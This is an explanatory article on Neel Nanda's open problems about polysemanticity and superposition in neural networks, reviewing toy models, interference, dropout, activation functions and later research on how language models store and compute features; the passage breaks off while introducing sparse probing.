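# Neel Nanda's open problems on polysemanticity and superposition (2022–23)

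## What the list asks and the toy model it starts from

"Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition" is a list of 45 research problems about how neural networks store information. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda posted it on the forum LessWrong on 3 January 2023, as the fifth post in a sequence called "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights and internal activity how it arrives at its outputs. All 45 problems concern one obstacle to this, which is that networks seem to represent many more properties of their inputs than they have neurons.

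Nanda wrote mainly for newcomers to the field who wanted something specific to work on. Within days, *AI improving AI* (2023), an issue of the newsletter ML & AI Safety Updates, advertised the sequence and a hackathon that the newsletter's editors were planning with Nanda for 20 January.

Each problem has a number, from 4.1 to 4.45, and a letter for its difficulty. Nanda estimated that an A problem takes a beginner with some preparation between a few days and two weeks, a B problem takes at least several weeks, and a C problem could easily fill a two- or three-month internship. A D problem is an ambitious but rough idea that somebody still has to turn into a project. Nanda called these grades very rough guesses, and some problems straddle two of them. A star marks the problems that Nanda found exciting, but 40 of the 45 have one, so the stars are little help in choosing between problems.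 Only four problems have a plain A, and 25 start at C or higher, so more than half of a list for newcomers calls for months of work.

The first twenty problems concern toy models, small networks trained on artificial data to isolate one phenomenon. Problems 4.21 to 4.34 apply the same questions to real language models. Problems 4.35 and 4.36 are about finding where a network represents some property chosen in advance, and 4.37 to 4.41 compare activation functions, the non-linear functions inside neurons, to see which makes the neurons easier to interpret. The last four are mostly about getting rid of superposition, although 4.45 refers to the open questions in the paper the list builds on.

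Jay Bailey turned the sequence into a shared online table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, to keep people from duplicating each other's work. It has columns for finished work, work in progress and requests for help. Of the 45 rows for this post, six list a name (4.1, 4.2 and 4.9 to 4.12), and only 4.1 links to a finished write-up. Kunvar signed up for five of the six in April and May 2023. The table is weak evidence of how much work people did, since they could work on a problem without signing up.

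### Features, neurons and superposition

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French". A layer's activity is a vector, or list of numbers, and the working hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in the space of these vectors. The dot product of the layer's activity with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present.

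If every feature had its own neuron, interpretability would be comparatively easy. Researchers could label the neurons one at a time, and could even show that a feature was absent by checking every neuron for it. There is some reason to expect this arrangement. Each neuron independently applies a non-linear function to its input, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Features that share a neuron therefore interfere with each other, which separate neurons would avoid. Researchers call a set of axes a privileged basis if there is a reason like this to expect features to line up with it.

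In practice, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported that neurons in large language models seem rarely to have one clean meaning. They explain this by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles. The overlap causes interference, which is the error that results when a reading of one feature also picks up others.

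Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, so it helps to keep the observation separate from the explanation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows this with two features that lie along two neuron axes. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so either feature can be read off without error. Inferring polysemanticity from superposition is safer, because if a layer has more features than neurons, some neuron has to respond to more than one of them, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out.

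### The ReLU output model

Whether a network would ever learn to use superposition is a question one can settle by training a small one. Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs x with n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses these n numbers linearly into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then restores them:

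h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Nanda's post calls this the ReLU output model. W is a matrix with one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i in the small space. The network uses the same matrix for compression and for recovery, so that its output for feature i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU( |Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ ).

The first term is the signal, the sum is the interference from all the other features, and bᵢ is an adjustable offset, the bias. Training minimises the squared error, in which each feature counts according to its importance Iᵢ:

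L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

Without the ReLU, the best solution is to represent only the m most important features and drop the rest, however sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues trained both versions with 20 features and 5 dimensions. As long as the features were usually on, the ReLU version did the same as the linear one. When they made the features rarer, the ReLU version began to store extra features in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

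The reason is that when features are rare, nearly every non-empty input contains exactly one active feature, so these inputs dominate the error. The only possible interference on them is that an absent feature reads as slightly positive or slightly negative. If the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative, the reading falls below zero and the ReLU sets it to zero, leaving no error. If the overlap is slightly positive, a small negative bias can push the reading below zero too, though it also shrinks the true values somewhat.

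The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let W = [1, −1] and b = 0, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, then h = 0.8 and the output is (0.8, 0), which is correct. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), which underestimates the first feature and misses the second. No decoder could recover both this input and (0.3, 0), because they produce the same h.

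How much this matters depends on p = 1 − S, the probability that a feature is on. If the two features are independent and p = 0.01, exactly one is on about 2% of the time and both are on 0.01% of the time. When both are on, the squared error is twice the square of the smaller value. This error averages 1/3, so the expected error overall is p²/3. A network that stored only x₁ and always output zero for x₂ would have an expected error of p/3, which is 100 times larger at p = 0.01.

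This trade-off depends on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues analyzed the same encoding for features that are either on, with probability p, or off. With a ReLU, the readout explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are, because half of the variance in h always comes from the other feature.

### Two kinds of interference

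Nanda distinguished two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when only one of the overlapping features is present, and the network has to output zero for the absent feature while still measuring the other. In the example, this happens when x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ is off, and the ReLU handles it. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are present, as in the case that came out as (0.3, 0). The toy models of the 2022 paper mostly learn to handle alternating interference and fail at simultaneous interference. Nanda attributed this to how rarely the features occur together. If each is independently present with probability p, alternating interference occurs with probability of about 2p and simultaneous interference with probability p², so when p is small, simultaneous interference hardly affects the training error.

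The argument assumes that features are independent, but properties of real text often aren't. If two features always occur together, both are on with probability p, and an opposite pair such as [1, −1] would be a very bad choice. Elhage and colleagues found that trained toy models avoid this arrangement. Where there is room, correlated features end up at right angles, and features that rarely occur together end up opposed. The toy models therefore avoid simultaneous interference through the way they arrange features, and it remained unclear whether any network could handle it directly. Problem 4.16 is to build a toy model that must do so, and 4.28 is to find an example in a real language model.

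### Sudden switches and regular shapes

The two-feature case also shows why superposition sets in abruptly. A model can put two features into one dimension in three natural ways: keep only the first (W = [1, 0]), keep only the second (W = [0, 1]) or store both as opposites (W = [1, −1]). The expected error of each is a smooth function of the features' sparsity and importance. Where two of these functions cross, the best solution jumps from one arrangement to another. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. To check it, they varied the features' sparsity and the importance of the second feature, from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and trained ten networks at each setting. The networks showed the same sharp boundaries as the calculation.

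With more dimensions, the arrangements become more complex. In an experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network arranged features in opposite pairs, two to a dimension, over a wide range of sparsity. At other levels of sparsity, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons in separate parts of the space. In a pentagon, five features share two dimensions at angles of 72 degrees. Each direction has an overlap of about −0.81 with the two features across from it and about 0.31 with its two neighbours. The ReLU removes the negative overlap, and these solutions have a slightly negative bias to counter the positive overlap.

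The shapes change with the data. When the experimenters made one of the five features more common, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the fifth feature. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that some of this tidy behavior was peculiar to their toy model. Nanda turned that doubt into problem 4.25, which is to find out whether any of these shapes exist inside a language model.

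### Storing features and computing them

The ReLU output model is a poor guide to polysemantic neurons in one respect, because its middle layer has no neurons. The model applies no non-linearity to h itself, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust W to match, and get a network that behaves identically. The model therefore captures only part of what happens in a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and this is the point of Nanda's other distinction.

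In bottleneck superposition, the network compresses features that already exist into a smaller linear space, in a way that lets later layers recover them. This happens mainly in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. It also happens inside attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Nanda thought bottleneck superposition had to be real because GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, can distinguish the roughly 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary with a residual stream of only 768 dimensions.

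Neuron superposition is about computation. It occurs when there are more features than neurons immediately after a non-linear activation function, so the layer must have computed more new features than it has neurons. The 2022 paper has one small model of this kind, which computes absolute values, but most of its results concern compression.

Nanda judged neuron superposition to be the more important of the two, because without understanding it, researchers cannot identify which features a model represents or reverse engineer how it computes them. It also puzzled him more. In a linear space, the contributions of two features add up, so a later layer can subtract the second if it can detect that feature elsewhere. But if the first feature contributes 0.3 to a ReLU neuron's input and the second contributes −0.5, the neuron outputs zero, and a later layer cannot recover the first feature's contribution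 from that output. Because this makes interference much worse, it was not obvious to Nanda that neuron superposition would benefit a network, although it did seem to occur.

Later theory supports treating storing features and computing them separately. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose result Shi and colleagues review, studied families of sparse logical tasks. A network of fixed depth and limited numerical precision that can carry out every task in such a family needs a width of at least roughly the square root of the number of features it computes. For a layer that only stores those features, a width that grows like the logarithm of their number is enough.

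### What Nanda hoped for, and how the list has aged

Nanda wanted clearer concepts, since it was unclear even how much superposition a typical model has. He expected these to come from noticing something confusing about transformers and building a toy model of it. But he considered toy models useless if researchers learned nothing about real models from them, so he also asked for well-studied cases from actual language models: a neuron that truly has one meaning, features arranged in a pentagon in a residual stream, or a feature spread over several neurons that someone has fully reverse engineered. Finally, he wanted practical ways to find the directions that correspond to features and to tell whether a given feature lines up with neurons at all.

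Nanda was most excited by a feedback loop between the first two aims, in which toy models supply hypotheses to test on real models and real models supply new puzzles for toy models. The field moved fastest on the practical aim. Nanda later added a note at the top of the post saying that work on sparse autoencoders, wide one-layer networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few active units, had substantially changed which of the problems matter. On 19 July 2024, he edited the introduction to the whole sequence to say that the sequence was fairly out of date, did not discuss sparse autoencoders at all, and was no longer something he recommended as a source of problems to work on.

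Others have drawn up newer lists. In 2024 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, credited Nanda's sequence with helping people into the field but published its own project ideas, with sparse dictionary methods at the top, because many of the older ideas no longer reflected the frontier of research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose 29 authors include Nanda, covered the whole field. In September 2026 Shi and colleagues assessed 50 questions from that review and from the 2022 paper. They counted two as answered, six as having negative findings, 31 as partly answered, three as needing reformulation and eight as open.

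## Projects with toy models: how to set one up and what they found

Nanda thought toy models tended to be harder to work with than real transformers, the opposite of what newcomers tend to expect. Analysing a small network is manageable, but it is hard to find one that is simple enough to analyse and still contains whatever was confusing about the real model. Nanda had seen several projects fail at this step, even though their toy models were interesting in themselves.

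Nanda advised researchers to distil the confusing point into a small task and a small network, then to criticise this setup before analysing it, preferably with a friend, by listing its assumptions and the ways it differs from a real model. During the analysis, they should keep the original confusion in mind and change the model whenever they think of a closer match. Nanda also advised people to work on real language models first, to learn what needs explaining.

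Nanda's own first attempt at a superposition model had the ReLU in the wrong place, on the compressed layer instead of the output:

h = ReLU(Wx + c)

x′ = Wᵀh + b

Putting a ReLU on the hidden layer h was a mistake. The features already exist before the bottleneck, so there is nothing to compute there, and the ReLU only destroys information by cutting off half of every axis. A ReLU on the output is useful because it removes interference. During training, the hidden biases c became so large that Wx + c was always positive, so the hidden ReLU changed nothing. The output was then WᵀWx plus a constant, which a large negative b cancelled. This left a linear model, which does not benefit from superposition.

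### Dropout

Problem 4.1 has the fullest direct answer of the first twenty problems. It asks whether dropout on h gives the ReLU output model a privileged basis. Dropout is a training method that randomly sets each unit of a layer to zero with a fixed probability r. Without dropout, the model has no privileged basis, because any rotation O of the hidden space cancels out in the output (WᵀOᵀOWx = WᵀWx). Dropout breaks this symmetry by zeroing individual coordinates of h, but it isn't obvious whether features should then move towards the axes or away from them.

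Lewis Smith tested this in April 2023 by training many models with two hidden dimensions. Smith gave all features equal importance so that any one of them could mark the orientation of the whole arrangement. In each model, Smith chose the feature with the longest direction, to be sure that the model represented it, and plotted where it pointed. When features were present 20% of the time, these markers spread evenly around the circle without dropout, avoided the axes at low dropout rates, and lined up with the axes above a rate of about 50%. Larger models also showed alignment at high dropout rates. With dense features the effect was weak or absent, and Smith did not know why.

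Dropout noise partly explains why features avoid the axes. To read a feature with unit direction u, the model adds up u₁² and u₂² over whichever coordinates survive. The variance of this sum is r(1 − r)(u₁⁴ + u₂⁴). The last factor is 1 on an axis and ½ on the diagonal, so the reading varies less for a feature that uses both coordinates. But deleting a coordinate makes two perpendicular features on the diagonals overlap, which never happens to two features on the axes. This does not explain why the balance between these effects shifts near 50%.

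Edoardo Pona's *Superposition and Dropout* examines how much superposition remains when toy models are trained with dropout. With five sparse features and two dimensions, the ordinary model arranged the features in a pentagon, while the models with dropout formed at most opposite pairs along the axes. Dropout also made the models less accurate, which could have explained the difference, so Pona trained a model without dropout only until it was equally inaccurate. It still had much more superposition. Pona suggested that a feature spread over k units escapes dropout untouched with probability (1 − r)ᵏ, where r is the dropout rate, so spreading a feature over more units makes it more likely to be disrupted. The one exception was when features were common and differed in importance, where dropout led to faint representations of the less important ones.

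In *Experiments in Superposition*, a hackathon report, Thaman, Rigg and colleagues (2023) also found that dropout suppresses opposite pairs. The report is inconsistent about whether dropout aligns features with the axes. According to one passage, high dropout discourages alignment, but according to another, alignment returns above 50% dropout. The second passage fits the other two studies, so the answer to problem 4.1 is that dropout does create a privileged basis, at least for sparse features.

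### How often features occur, and what values they take

Problem 4.4 mixes common and rare features. Thaman and colleagues reported that common features share dimensions less and rare ones more, but they gave no measurements, and the result changed when they made the rare features more important. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the same question with 10,000 features whose frequencies followed a power law. Frequent features did take up more of the space and had less interference. In a narrow model, many rare features got no direction at all, and they gained directions roughly in order of frequency as the model became wider.

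Guo and colleagues found something similar when all features are equally frequent. A narrow model represents some of these identical features and ignores the rest, and it always represents more features than it has dimensions. The width needed to give every feature a direction grows like E log(n/E), where E is the number of features active in an average input. Extra dimensions reduce the error only slowly until the model reaches this width, after which the error falls roughly as 1/m.

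Problems 4.7 to 4.9 change the values that an active feature can take. These values affect how accurately the pentagon restores a feature. Suppose all five directions have squared length 1.447 and every bias is −0.447. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are 0, its own output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours each overlap with it by 0.309 × 1.447 = 0.447, which the bias cancels, and the ReLU removes the negative readings of the other two. The pentagon thus restores a single feature of value 1 without error. But if the feature has the value 0.5, its output is 0.724 − 0.447, or about 0.28, and values below about 0.31 give an output of 0.

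To restore two different non-zero values correctly, the model needs squared length 1 and bias 0, but then the neighbours' outputs are non-zero too. Features that are always 0 or 1 (4.7) therefore suit a pentagon perfectly, but the values 1, 2 and 3 (4.8) do not. The range from 0.5 to 1 (4.9) lies in between. If the neighbours must stay at zero, the best length leaves an error of about 1.6% of the feature's mean square, compared with 8% for the original range from 0 to 1.

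Guo and colleagues found the same tendency in large models. When they held the mean value of active features fixed and increased the spread, the error rose. Less predictably, the model represented all the features at a smaller width. Features that are constant when active are easier to store accurately, but the model must be wider before it stores all of them.

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved how much superposition can help at best in a close relative of this model. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power such as t³, dropped the bias and used values symmetric around zero. In the cubic case, the largest possible reduction in error without superposition is of order pm, where p is the probability that a feature is on. With superposition it is of order pm³, if p is below about 1/m³ and there are more than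 m³ features. The proof does not cover ReLU.

### GELU against ReLU

Problem 4.10 is to replace ReLU with GELU, a smoother function common in language models, and 4.11 is to find a toy model in which the difference matters. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. Near zero it is approximately x/2 + 0.4x², and for moderately negative inputs it is slightly negative instead of zero. For an opposite pair with W = [1, −1], if the first feature is 0.8 and the second is absent, ReLU returns (0.8, 0) and GELU returns (0.63, −0.17). Enlarging W until the two functions agree doesn't solve this, because W also sets the size of the output. One would therefore expect somewhat less superposition with GELU.

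Lad and Kostolansky (2023) found in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* that, with two features and one dimension, ReLU models almost always stored both features once sparsity passed 0.9, while GELU models often kept just one. Of the six activation functions they tried, only ReLU plateaued at exactly two features per dimension. A later LessWrong post that reran the toy model also described GELU as a softer ReLU with slightly less superposition. Thaman and colleagues reported more superposition with GELU, but they mixed common and rare features and gave no measure of superposition, so the conflicting results may be about different things.

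Lad and Kostolansky found heavy superposition with the sigmoid function and the LessWrong rerun found little, although both put the function at the output of a compressing network, so the designs do not fully explain the difference. The measure may be part of the reason. Lad and Kostolansky reported nearly 20 features per dimension for sigmoid in a model with 200 features and 20 dimensions, where the average cannot exceed 10. The usual measure adds up the squared lengths of the feature directions, so it counts one long direction as several features. Sigmoid may produce long directions because it needs large inputs to get close to 0 or 1.

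Squaring is a promising task for problem 4.11. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is |x|, but GELU(ax) + GELU(−ax) is close to 0.8a²x² when a is small. Two GELU neurons can therefore compute x² almost exactly over a limited range, while ReLU neurons can only approximate it with many straight pieces. Thaman and colleagues trained both kinds of network on x² and saw more extreme weights with GELU, but did not investigate the difference.

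### Functions that need neurons

All of this concerns storage. The absolute value model of Elhage and colleagues takes sparse features between −1 and 1 and has to compute the absolute value of each:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing n absolute values separately takes 2n neurons. In a trained network with fewer neurons, features share them. Shi and colleagues describe one such arrangement, which Nanda's list calls asymmetric superposition. Suppose a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight ½, and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. Each feature then reaches its own output at the right size. B leaks into A's output with a factor of only ¼, but A leaks into B's with a factor of 4. Most of the interference is therefore in B's output, where the network can suppress it. A different neuron that responds to A can push that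 output far below zero, and the final ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Problems 4.3, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.14 replace the absolute value with other functions. Before looking for superposition in such a model, one has to know how many neurons each function takes on its own:

| Problem | Function | One hidden layer of ReLUs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | x² on [0, 1] | k straight pieces, error up to 1/(4k²) | k |
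| 4.5 | x AND y, inputs 0 or 1 | ReLU(x + y − 1) | 1 |
| 4.5 | x OR y, inputs 0 or 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | 1 |
| 4.6 | max(x, y), inputs in [0, 1] | ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) | 2 |
| 4.14 | max of abs(x) and abs(y) | half of abs(x + y) + abs(x − y) | 4 |

The last row raises a difficulty with one of Nanda's suggestions. In problem 4.14, he asks for a toy model that needs several hidden layers and suggests max(|x|, |y|) as the task. But this equals (|x + y| + |x − y|)/2, and each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so one hidden layer of four ReLUs is enough.

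Computing max(0, x, y) does need two layers. Each ReLU in a single hidden layer bends the output equally sharply along an entire straight line. The function max(0, x, y) bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin, which no sum of full-line bends can reproduce. Two layers suffice, because the function equals ReLU(ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)).

### What theory allows

In Problem 4.13, Nanda suggests giving a network one output for every pair of inputs. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out a version in which each output is the AND of two inputs. The obvious network has one neuron per pair, or about m²/2 neurons for m inputs. In theirs, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read off "A and B", one averages the neurons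 that read both. Other active inputs sometimes set off some of these neurons too, but if few inputs are on at once, they rarely set off many, so the average stays close to the right answer.

The number of neurons then grows only as a power of log m, or roughly as √m if the inputs are also in superposition (the abstract quotes a weaker m^(2/3)). These results apply to very large m. Shi and colleagues point out that the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. An error tolerance of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, giving more than one neuron per pair of features.

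In networks with several layers (4.14), small errors can accumulate. Hänni and colleagues insert layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1, and they sketch a proof that a network of width d can then imitate logical circuits of width about d^1.5 and considerable depth. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, avoid the accumulation with a construction that computes ANDs exactly when only a few inputs are on, so any number of copies can be chained. It routes most inputs to overlapping channels, each set aside for particular outputs.

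Hänni and colleagues compute the ANDs of all pairs of m inputs with about √m neurons, whereas Adler and Shavit's lower bound would require roughly m or more. The two results are compatible because the bound is for an architecture that can handle any chosen list of ANDs. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, which can have a much shorter description than an arbitrary list.

### What training finds

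Training may not find the weights that theory shows would work. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks with 1,000 neurons on all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, with three inputs on at a time. The networks learned a different solution from the theoretical one. Every neuron used every input, with one of two weights, for instance 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

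For any pair of inputs, this produces four classes of neurons: those that give both inputs the positive weight (class A), those that give both the negative weight (class C), and two mixed classes. With a bias of 0.05 and both inputs on, class A outputs 0.25 and the others output zero. With one input on, class A and one of the mixed classes output 0.15. Adding A and C, subtracting the mixed classes and multiplying by four therefore gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The remaining inputs add noise, which averages out over many neurons. A different combination of the same classes gives OR, which for inputs of 0 and 1 is the pairwise maximum that Nanda suggested in 4.13. The networks kept this dense arrangement even when they had enough neurons to give each pair its own. The arrangement began to break down when ten or more inputs were on.

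On a simpler task, Braun and colleagues had trained a network with 50 neurons to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like neuron superposition. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the architecture. The network received its inputs through a random embedding, together with a connection that bypassed the neurons, and this was equivalent to training it on ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the features slightly. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage vanished, and a network that had already learned the apparent solution lost it on further training. Attacking the assumptions, as Nanda suggests, should reveal hidden differences of this sort.

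In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and changed the loss. With squared error, the network still computed half of the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the solution that computes only half. Every exponent they tried above 2 had the same effect.

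Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does this. Each feature has a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of ten to twelve features. When they moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature with an equally long code, the network's strongest output was always the other feature. A description consisting of three numbers and a list of which neurons belong to which code came within 13% of the trained network's loss. The network's outputs are systematically too small, which reduces leakage into inactive features.

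Nanda had doubted whether neuron superposition was worth the interference it causes, and for this task he was right under squared error. But his doubt doesn't hold in general. The absolute value model shares neurons under squared error, and so do Newgas's AND networks, which were trained with extra weight on the rarer cases.

### Attention heads and stranger networks

Problem 4.15 is whether attention heads can be in superposition too, so that a layer attends to more kinds of things than it has heads and spreads each kind over several heads. Anthropic's interpretability team discussed this in its May 2023 research update. Thaman and colleagues tried to induce it by training a one-layer transformer without neurons to add six-digit numbers, using 32 heads of only two dimensions each. The model reached about 98% accuracy. By leaving on only one head at a time, they found that different combinations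 of heads contributed to different pairs of digits. This shows that heads cooperate, but the hundred digit pairs are not a hundred independent features, because addition has a regular structure. At least one head appeared to place the digits roughly on a circle. A cleaner test would have been Nanda's suggestion of training on many unrelated rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, predict A".

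Problem 4.16, on simultaneous interference, has a partial answer. In the models of Guo and colleagues, dozens of features are active in every input, so several normally interfere at once. If such a model represents 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with 50 active on average, the interference on each reading has a standard deviation of about 0.25, while an active feature averages 1. The model keeps all overlaps small and uses a negative bias to suppress weak readings, which is different from telling apart two strong features on the same line.

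In 2025, Zephaniah Roe and Rick Goldstein fitted dozens of features into two dimensions without a ReLU, even though other features were weakly active in nearly every training example. But their loss ignored false readings of every feature except the one the network had to report, and they tested the network on inputs with a single feature, so the result does not settle problem 4.16. It is closer to problem 4.12, which asks for a toy model of classification, where the right answer only has to score highest.

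Problems 4.17 to 4.20 ask for networks that violate the usual assumptions about features. Problem 4.17, which asks for a non-linear representation, has the best answer. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude instead of in a different direction. Nanda had worried that researchers could not tell such a representation from a feature the network had yet to compute. Csordás and colleagues could change individual stored tokens by intervening at the right scale, which is good evidence that the network uses this format. But it uses the format for memory, and Nanda's proposed test was whether a network can compute further features without first making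 the representation linear.

Problem 4.20 is to find a task on which networks can learn different sets of features. A weak example is easy to find. When a narrow model represents only some of many identical features, chance alone decides which ones. A more interesting example would be two networks that divide the same information into different features. There is still no good example of this, of a network without a definite number of features (4.18), or of one whose activity does not break down into separately understandable parts at all (4.19).

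## Projects on real language models: tracing features in neurons and directions

Problems 4.21 to 4.41 cover the search for features in real language models, starting with the linear spaces that carry information between layers and then moving to the neurons. Researchers have to guess which properties of text the network represents, find where it stores them and check that it uses them, whereas in a toy model the experimenter chooses the features and can read their directions off the weights.

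### Storage in attention heads and the residual stream

Problem 4.21 concerns induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated phrases. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text and "Harry" comes up again, an induction head attends to "Potter" and copies it to the output. In GPT-2 Small, the head has to copy the token through a 64-dimensional vector, although there are about 50,000 possible tokens. That is nearly 800 tokens per dimension, compared with about 65 in the residual stream.

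Random directions give a rough estimate of the interference. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, which is 0.036 in the 768-dimensional residual stream and 0.125 in the 64-dimensional head. Among 50,000 random directions, the largest overlap with a given direction is about 0.15 in the residual stream and about 0.5 in the head. Nanda expected the softmax, which turns the model's final scores into probabilities, to remove much of this interference. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so if each token's score is 20 times its overlap with the copied token, the right token gets over 99% of the probability. Real token directions are not random, though, and the problem is to find out how the head arranges them.

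Nanda recommends starting with singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix that maps tokens to 64-number vectors into patterns, each with a direction and a strength. If only a few strengths are large, the head effectively uses only a few dimensions. However, the directions are always at right angles, so there can be at most 64 of them. The method can find the space that holds the features, but not the overlapping directions inside it. Problem 4.22 is the same question about the head that passes the previous token's identity to an induction head, and Problem 4.23 is the same question about the heads that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

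Like the hidden layer of the ReLU output model, the residual stream should have no privileged basis, so its individual coordinates should have no special meaning. Yet in large transformers some coordinates take extreme values. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates did so in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters. Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suspected that the limited precision of computer arithmetic was the cause. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. These models performed just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the residual stream, which makes precision an unlikely cause. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attribute the extreme values to the training algorithm Adam, which rescales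 the updates to each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the computer stores the weights. An extreme coordinate is therefore weak evidence that its axis is dedicated to a feature.

Problem 4.24 tests the ReLU output model's prediction that very important features get dimensions of their own. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position in the text and adds it to the token's vector. According to Nanda, these position vectors take up only 6 to 20 of the 768 dimensions, excluding the first position, which is often odd. Other features could still overlap with this small space. Song and Zhong examined this in *Uncovering Hidden Geometry in Transformers via Disentangling Position and Context* (2023) by averaging activations over many texts at each position and over all positions in each text. In GPT-2 and other models, the position averages formed a low-dimensional curve, often a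 spiral, almost at right angles to the differences between texts. This supports Nanda's prediction, though averages over whole texts reveal little about features that appear on single tokens.

### Circles and clusters

Nanda thought opposite pairs were the toy-model shape most likely to occur in a language model (4.25). He also gave an example of how features might share space. The difference between "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" matters only when the next token is probably a day of the week, so the direction that separates them could overlap with a feature such as "this is Python code" without doing much harm.

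Researchers have mostly found other shapes. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, in calendar order. By editing these circles, they showed that the models use them for questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The circle of days differs from the toy model's pentagon, whose features are independent, so it doesn't matter which of them are neighbours. The circle also leaves Nanda's point about sharing unsettled, because it shows how the days lie relative to each other but not what else uses the same plane.

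Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain such circles by correlations between features. They trained the ReLU output model to store, in 1,000 dimensions, which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, and seasonal words lay near the months they occur with. When "December" and "Christmas" appear together, their overlap helps the model recover "Christmas" instead of interfering. If a passage mentions every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" cancel out.

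The arrangement depends on how many dimensions the model has. Prieto and colleagues also used 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. The model arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and at right angles when it had twelve. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours shared directions. Giving d features directions of unit length takes a total squared weight of d, while projecting correlated features onto m shared dimensions takes only m. In the Wikipedia models, related words clustered at 200 dimensions and less strongly at 800, but adding weight decay restored the clusters.

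These results count against the idea behind problem 4.26, that features which occur together get nearly perpendicular directions. Anthropic's researchers have also seen related features cluster in real language models. But Prieto and colleagues based their explanation on small autoencoders, and no one has yet shown that language models form clusters for the same reason.

### Finding the neurons for a feature

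*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which Nanda helped supervise, is the main study of problems 4.29 to 4.31, 4.35 and 4.36. It uses linear probes, classifiers that predict a named feature from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron, so its success shows that the layer contains the information but not which neurons carry it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limited each probe to k neurons and varied k from 256 down to 1.

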